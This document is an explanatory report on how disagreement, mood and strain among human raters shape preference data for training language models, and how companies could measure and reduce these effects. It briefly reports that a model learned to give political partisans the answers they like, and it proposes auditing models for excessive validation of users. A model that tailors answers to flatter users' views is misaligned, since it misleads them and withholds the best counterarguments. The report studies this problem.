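When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, the result changed for 14% of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new results were better. With 20 labels per person, the labels predicted for a simulated conservative juror may depend a good deal on how other conservatives labelled comments.

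Newer work tends to share information between raters in a similar way. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters who often agree and trains on each group's labels. This worked better than majority voting or modelling every rater individually. Like the hate speech and toxicity studies, this work used classification tasks, so the gains may not carry over to preference labels.

The evidence from chatbot preferences is less encouraging. PRISM has only about 19.5 comparisons per user, according to *EXACT* (2026). In that paper's tests, a separate reward model for each user predicted that user's choices with 50 to 59% accuracy, depending on the underlying language model. Guessing would get 50%. These models were a baseline for a different method, so better tuning might help, but 20 comparisons are probably too few to learn much about a person.

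### Mixtures of groups and the worst-off group

A developer can also train a few group reward models instead of thousands of personal ones. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this without asking raters which group they belong to. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on its assigned raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

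The language model's training then aims to

maximise, over possible language models, the lowest average reward of any group

At each step, the software finds the group that gives the current responses the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed what happens with a single reward model when one group outnumbers another:

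| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A related test compared trained language models with the starting model. With a 10:1 mix and a single reward model, the trained model won 56% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The worst-off rule raised these figures to 58% and 56%.

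GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, and the two groups were designed to have sharply different preferences. Real raters would be harder to sort into groups. *PRISM-X* (2026) finds that simulated users are much more alike than real ones, and that they predict individual judgements much less reliably than people repeat their own.

The worst-off rule would suit some political questions. In the approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, the side that liked the balanced answer less still gave it 0.68, well above the lower of the two sides' ratings for either one-sided answer. The rule would therefore choose the balanced answer whatever the mix of raters.

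Those ratings share a scale from 0 to 1, but reward models trained on comparisons don't. Adding 10 to every score from one group's model wouldn't change that model's predicted choices, but it could change which group counts as worst off, so the developer has to decide how to align the scales. The rule also gives a small group with unusual preferences a lot of influence. If the software has created that group by mistake, everyone else is served less well as a result.

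Even without the worst-off rule, a mixture of reward models can represent circular preferences, which a single set of scores can't. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Three reward models, one for each third, can reproduce this pattern. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a method that fits a small set of reward models to the observed choices without first sorting raters into groups.

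### What comparisons can't reveal

The college admissions example showed that comparisons can hide which response is worth most on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value users can lose as a result. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to users to the average value the method achieves. With a distortion of 2, users might get half the value they could have had.

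Their theory assumes that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (value of A − value of B))

Here β measures how reliably choices follow values. When β is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 picks A about 99% of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

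This minimum is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5 and 5 when β is 10.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.1. On average, the special answer is worth 0.2 and each of the others 0.08. But the special answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority nearly always choose it and the majority only mildly prefer the others. Every comparison is therefore close to an even split, and the special answer can't be identified from the data even though it is worth two and a half times as much as any other.

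When β is large, the worst-case distortion of ordinary RLHF and DPO is at least about twice the minimum any method can achieve, and it can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the language model close to its starting point. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat more than half the time, rather than scoring responses one by one. These results describe worst cases, so they don't show how much value typical training loses.

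Several comparisons from each user could help, because a method could then distinguish people who always choose the special answer from those who are nearly indifferent. Even with such data, the same minimum applies to many standard methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, but Gölz and colleagues do not rule out better results from more sophisticated methods. This is a good reason to record which labels came from the same person.

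Giving different groups different answers can also reduce the loss. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that one model can meet the minimum for many overlapping groups at once, though small groups need more data. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, that group's distortion can approach 1, which means almost no loss.

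One test of the method used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion (lower is better) averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with the same mixture of coffees for everyone. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning came from not favouring the majority's tastes. In a similar test with AI-generated ratings of six answers to a science question, the method scored 1.07, while choosing answers at random scored 1.74.

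### When a mood becomes part of the person

These theories and models mostly treat each person's preferences as stable. If a rater's mood varies while they label, its effects will mostly average out. But if someone labels only during one bad week, a model of that rater will treat the effects of their mood as lasting preferences.

Mixtures have a similar problem. Raters who worked during a hard month might make similar choices because of it, and a mixture model could group them together. The worst-off rule would then protect their temporary preferences as if they were those of a minority. A model that predicts a spread would capture the extra disagreement, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was politics, fatigue or an unclear instruction.

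A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that a person's preference labels vary over time. Ten participants compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. In some of the other cases, they may have changed their answer only to "about the same", and the test doesn't show whether mood, memory or chance caused the changes. Unlike most of the evidence on raters' consistency, though, it measures preference labels directly.

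Some newer methods allow for changing preferences. *PEARL* (2026), for example, handles users whose preferences partly drift. But drift is a lasting change that a model should follow, whereas a developer would usually want to ignore the effects of a rater's temporary bad mood.

A model could separate the two by extending the earlier formula for warmth. For rater i in session t, the difference between two responses would be

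r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + (w + uᵢ + vᵢₜ) × (g(A) − g(B))

The difference in q depends only on the item. The average rater gives warmth a weight of w. Rater i's usual weight differs from w by uᵢ, and their weight in session t differs from their usual weight by vᵢₜ.

In the landlord example, the two responses have equal q, their warmth differs by 1, and w is 0.8. Suppose a rater who is usually rested likes sympathy a little more than most, with a uᵢ of 0.4. This rater would choose the sympathetic response 77% of the time, or 89% in a tired session with a vᵢₜ of 0.93. When building the final reward model, the developer could set vᵢₜ to zero and decide separately whether to keep uᵢ.

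To fit this model, the developer would need:

- an identifier for each rater and each session
- several sessions per rater, under different conditions
- several raters per pair of responses
- random assignment of pairs to sessions, with some pairs repeated

With 20 comparisons between a warm and a plain response from one tired session, the standard error on the shift of 0.93 would be about 0.6, even if the developer knew every other number in the formula. With 100 comparisons, it would still be about 0.3. The average effect of tiredness is much easier to estimate. If tiredness affected everyone equally, 2,000 comparisons from 100 raters' tired sessions would reduce the standard error to about 0.06. The model might also need a separate level of random error for each rater, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that raters in PluriHarms vary gradually in consistency,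 with no separate cluster of bad raters.

The formula can't remove a state that never changes. If a rater is tired in every session, the tiredness becomes part of uᵢ, and if the whole workforce is under strain for the entire contract, the strain becomes part of w.

### Privacy, partisanship and the final answer

These models rely on sensitive data. A jury balanced by party requires a record of each rater's politics, and a model that predicts how a particular worker would judge any political comment could reveal that worker's politics even after the company deletes the record. Inferring groups from raters' choices avoids having to ask about their politics, but the groups may still follow party lines.

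Modelling disagreement also makes it easier to give partisans the answers they like, as Mistral learned to do in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues. Adjusting a model's political judgements can require little training. In *Ideology as a Problem*, Xia, Tang and Li (2026) left a Llama model unchanged and trained only a small correction to its output. This raised its accuracy at labelling tweets as left, centre or right from 47% to 67%. A company could use similar corrections to match a user's politics, though the researchers didn't test the method on individual raters or study how users would respond.

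Personalisation is easier to defend for length and format, which were among the most common sources of disagreement in Zhang's data, than for political views. Giving short answers to a user who likes them does little harm, but a user who gets only agreeable answers about immigration may never see the best case against their view.

When everyone should get the same model, the developer still has to turn varied judgements into one way of behaving. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for a model: presenting several reasonable views in one answer, adopting a perspective the user requests, or varying its answers in the same proportions as a population. Each uses information about disagreement differently, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that much of the benefit is lost if training still selects a single target answer.

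A company that wants only one average score has little reason to use a complicated model. In the comparison by Ali and colleagues, averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all. But it costs little to store each rater's label with its grade, session and an anonymous identifier, and the company can still average the labels later. If it keeps only the majority vote, it can't recover who disagreed or how strongly.

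## How can a feedback programme test for these effects?

A company that stores each rater's labels with dates and sessions can look for effects of mood and strain in records it already has. This takes little work, but it can't show why the labels changed. Repeating some comparisons and asking raters how they feel gives better evidence, and a randomised experiment can show whether mood or strain caused the change.

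### Searching existing logs

A typical log records only which response the rater chose, so the company first has to pick a quality of the responses to track. To test the hypothesis about strain, it could track how often raters choose the more validating response. An AI judge would decide which response is more validating without seeing the rater's choice. The share of validating choices might drift during a session, change after a batch of distressing prompts, or jump for many raters on the same date.

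All of these patterns could have ordinary causes. A new version of the language model might write warmer responses, or new guidelines might tell raters to reward comfort. A regression can allow for such changes:

log-odds of choosing the more validating response = topic + model version + guideline version + rater + a × hours worked + b × recent distress

Here "recent distress" is the share of the rater's last 50 prompts that were distressing. The term for each rater makes the regression compare each rater with themselves, so a difference between early and late workers won't be mistaken for fatigue. If b were 0.4, a rater who was otherwise evenly split would choose the validating response about 60% of the time after 50 distressing prompts in a row.

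The company should also run this analysis on ordinary prompts alone, because a distressing prompt may itself call for a more validating answer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after such controls, and stronger if the drift persisted and followed raters' exposure to distressing material. Even that second result might arise because managers gave the most distressing work to raters who already judged differently.

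The study of Setswana tweets is a good example of a log audit, although it tracked agreement between raters and not the direction of their labels. Overall agreement was 0.76, which counts as excellent, but it dropped from 0.82 in the fourth batch to 0.64 in the fifth. Abdulmumin and colleagues checked whether the tweets had become harder, but agreement hardly varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly software recognised the language. They then compared the dates with the university calendar and found that the fifth batch overlapped with end-of-quarter tests. A company could compare its own batch dates with elections, service outages and changes in quotas, though one matching date is weak evidence because other things may have happened that week.

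Routine quality checks can miss drift. For the image dataset CIFAR-10H, crowd workers each labelled 200 images, with 10 attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a few workers whose accuracy changed during the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse, passing only six checks. Another passed eight, but their accuracy still fell in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose these workers because they drifted, so the examples don't show how common drift is. Attention checks would probably be even worse at catching a change in taste, because a rater who has come to prefer warmer answers can still pass every check.

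### Repeated comparisons and a mood question

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to deal with drifting labels. For preference data, a company could keep a fixed set of response pairs and include a few in each session unannounced. Because the pairs never change, harder prompts or a new model version can't explain a change in the labels. The company should leave weeks between repeats, so that raters are less likely to remember their answers, and swap the responses' positions on the screen. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest including reworded versions of an item to find preferences that depend on wording.

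The direction of the changes matters more than their number. In the 80 hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one person changed three labels to "annoying" and four from it, while the other changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Neither result suggests a consistent shift, but 80 repeats could reveal only a large one. If raters change their answer on 26% of repeats, about the rate Abercrombie and colleagues found, a programme would need about 2,300 repeats for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 3 percentage points. With 80 repeats, the shift would have to be about 16 points for the same chance of detection.

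A short question about mood and stress could show whether the changes follow how raters feel. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 crowd workers to pick one of nine moods before they started. About 74% picked a pleasant mood and 23% an unpleasant one. Workers in pleasant moods produced work of over 20% higher quality, on tasks such as reading distorted letters and identifying animals. But the researchers compared different people and didn't assign their moods, so something else, such as money worries, could have affected both mood and accuracy.

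A company that relies on raters' reported moods can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Affect and Creative Performance on Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Morris, Dontcheva and colleagues, 2013) found in three experiments on creative tasks that workers primed to feel happy did better, while workers who only reported feeling happy did worse. Asking the same raters about their mood in many sessions would help, because the company could compare each person's good and bad days.

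Asking raters about their mood may change their labels, just as asking about the weather changed people's answers in Schwarz and Clore's study. A company could wait to ask until the labelling is done, or ask in a random half of sessions and compare the labels with those from the other half.

Raters also need to know that their answers won't affect how much work they get. Beck describes a study in which about twice as many crowd workers said they had an autistic child when a task required it. If only cheerful or unstressed raters got work, many raters would presumably say they felt fine even when they didn't.

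### Changing conditions at random

In an experiment, the company assigns raters to conditions at random and has everyone compare the same pairs of responses. It could change any of the following:

| What changes | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Item order | Ordinary comparisons come before or after distressing ones | The effect could go in either direction |
| Breaks | Some raters rest for 10 minutes every hour | Rested raters may also work fewer hours |
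| Mood | Raters watch a sad, cheerful or neutral film clip | A brief mood may not resemble months of strain |

In Beck's work, raters judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. This is a contrast effect rather than affective priming, which would shift ratings the other way, so an experiment should test for shifts in both directions.

To find out whether the effect reaches the trained model, the company would train a reward model on each group's labels. It could follow the experiment on screen layouts, in which Kern and colleagues set aside the same 750 tweets for testing in every condition, trained ten models per condition with different random seeds, and averaged the results.

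*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) used a similar design to study preferences. In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 10 people to each of three groups and taught two of the groups different ways of judging behaviour in a simple grid world. All three groups compared the same pairs of behaviours, and the researchers learned reward functions from their choices. Deliberate teaching should change preferences more than a passing mood does, so a study of mood would probably need many more people.

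The company could then use each reward model to score new pairs of responses that differ mainly in warmth, and compare the models' average score gaps. To see how much two reward models differ by chance, it could shuffle the raters between the groups, retrain, and repeat this several times. If the original difference is no larger than the differences after shuffling, the experiment hasn't shown an effect on the reward model.

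### How many raters would it take?

Beck recommends working out the sample size before labelling starts, instead of collecting data until the money runs out. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent labels each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares choosing the response of interest in the two groups. Detecting a move from 0.50 to 0.53 takes about 4,400 labels per group.

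Labels from the same rater aren't independent, however, because some people generally like warmth more than others. If each rater gives 50 labels and the correlation between them is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each group then needs about 15,000 labels, or some 300 raters. Collecting more labels per rater would help very little, since even with 200 labels each, each group would still need about 240 raters.

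Testing every rater in both conditions is much more efficient, because a rater's usual taste for warmth cancels out when the company compares that person's two sessions:

| Design | Raters in total | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 50 labels per rater | 600 | 30,000 |
| Same raters in both conditions, 25 labels in each | About 166 | About 8,300 |

The second row assumes that the condition shifts everyone equally. If individual shifts varied around the average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the number of raters needed would rise to about 250. Half of the raters should start in each condition, with enough time between sessions for the first condition's effects to fade.

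A company can't assign or switch raters' party, so it has to compare separate groups of Democrats and Republicans. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about 300 raters from each party, and a gap would not prove that party itself was the cause.

An experiment on strain might need far fewer people. In the earlier example, the 3-point shift came from a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels. If everyone in one group were put into that altered state, the shift to detect would be the full 15 points, which takes only about 170 independent labels per group, or roughly a dozen raters with 50 labels each. A larger study would be wise, because a dozen people could easily be unusual and a film clip may have a weaker effect than a stressful job. If the vendor can change conditions only for whole teams, the number of teams may matter more than the number of raters.

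### Auditing the finished model

Outsiders rarely have access to logs or raters, but they can study what a model writes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma (such as grief or abuse), loneliness and attachment, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings, how closely it mirrors their emotional language, and how often it suggests professional help.

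One of the measures compares the number of validating sentences, V, with the number that redirect the user towards advice or outside help, R:

(V + 1) / (R + 1)

An answer with four validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2.5, while an answer with the reverse scores 0.4.

The planned pilot would use three versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B, saved after training on example answers, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has these tests:

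| What the pilot tests | Threshold for success |
|---|---|
| Whether the software matches independent labels | Kappa above 0.6 for categories, intraclass correlation above 0.7 for numerical measures |
| Whether new answers to the same prompts give similar results | Correlation above 0.7, or kappa above 0.6 for categories |
| Whether the features occur together on distressing prompts | The predicted pattern of correlations |
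| Whether validation is stronger on distressing prompts than neutral ones | A higher combined score |
| Whether that gap differs between versions | More than 0.3 standard deviations, and p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests |
| Whether refusals on borderline safety prompts differ between versions | At least one significant difference after correction |

The pilot may be too small for the fifth test. If a prompt's scores correlate at 0.7 between two versions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.13 standard deviations. After correction for three comparisons, the test would then often miss a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

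Even if the pilot succeeded completely, it would show only that the measures work and that the model's emotional style changed during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that it wouldn't show that raters' strain caused the change. Tülu 3 could have acquired the style from GPT-4o. A negative result would also be weak evidence about models with different training data. No results seem to have appeared as of early December 2026.

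### Consent, distress and private data

A company can reduce the risk of retraumatising raters by randomly choosing some to receive relief, such as longer breaks or fewer disturbing prompts, instead of choosing some to be distressed. If it introduces the change team by team in random order, every team eventually benefits.

Raters should know in advance what they may see. In *SEER* (2025), before people marked emotional passages, they confirmed that they understood they might see offensive or sexual content and wanted to take part. A study of strain should also let raters stop without losing pay or future work. Explaining the exact hypothesis beforehand could influence the labels, so the company may have to explain it afterwards and let raters withdraw their data.

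The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets companies process data about political opinions or health only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. Consent is a weak legal basis when the company controls people's work, because they may not feel free to refuse. A single mood rating might not count as health data, but a questionnaire about trauma symptoms almost certainly would. The EU's AI Act also bans the use of AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company could not easily replace the mood question with webcam monitoring. In the US, the rules vary by state.

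An outside research group could hold the survey answers, link them to labels with a random code, and give the company only group results. The linked records would still be personal data as long as someone could reconnect them to a name. Small groups need extra care, since a result for a vendor's four conservative raters could reveal how each of them judges political responses.

### Do breaks and task rotation work?

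Experts on content moderation recommend several protections that a feedback programme could adopt cheaply. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderators' mental health, suggests limits on daily exposure and describes similar risks for people who test AI models. *Behind the screen*, from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), also recommends limiting exposure, along with adequate breaks and more say for workers.

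Some labelling projects already use breaks or short batches. The platform in *Construction and Evaluation of Mandarin Multimodal Emotional Speech Database* (2024) forced raters to stop for 10 minutes after each hour, and *SEER* split its 200 items into surveys of 20 to reduce fatigue. Both measures proved practical, but neither paper reports testing whether they improved the labels.

Protections that sound sensible can fail. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough and Lewitzka tested whether imagining bulletproof glass would protect people who viewed graphic images. The technique had no clear effect on intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood, and they advise against recommending it to moderators. In the experiment that Savio and colleagues describe, experienced moderators had higher stress after seeing cute pictures during breaks. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) review both protections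 for moderators and ways to evaluate them. A company could use these evaluation methods before adopting a measure widely.

Mixing distressing items with ordinary ones may be easier on raters, as Sparrow's developers suspected, but it could make the labels worse because raters would make more of the ordinary comparisons straight after distressing ones. Alternating days of safety work and preference work would separate them more, although strain that lasts for weeks would still carry over into the preference work. Nobody seems to have compared how these schedules affect preference labels.

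Better agreement between raters wouldn't prove that a new schedule had reduced bias. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone label a batch within the same short period, because agreement was highest when raters labelled a tweet at nearly the same time. But if a stressful week shifts all the raters' labels in the same direction, this schedule could raise agreement and concentrate the bias in one batch. A trial of breaks or rotation should therefore measure raters' distress and the direction of their labels as well as their agreement. If raters felt better but their labels stayed the same, the change would still be worth keeping.
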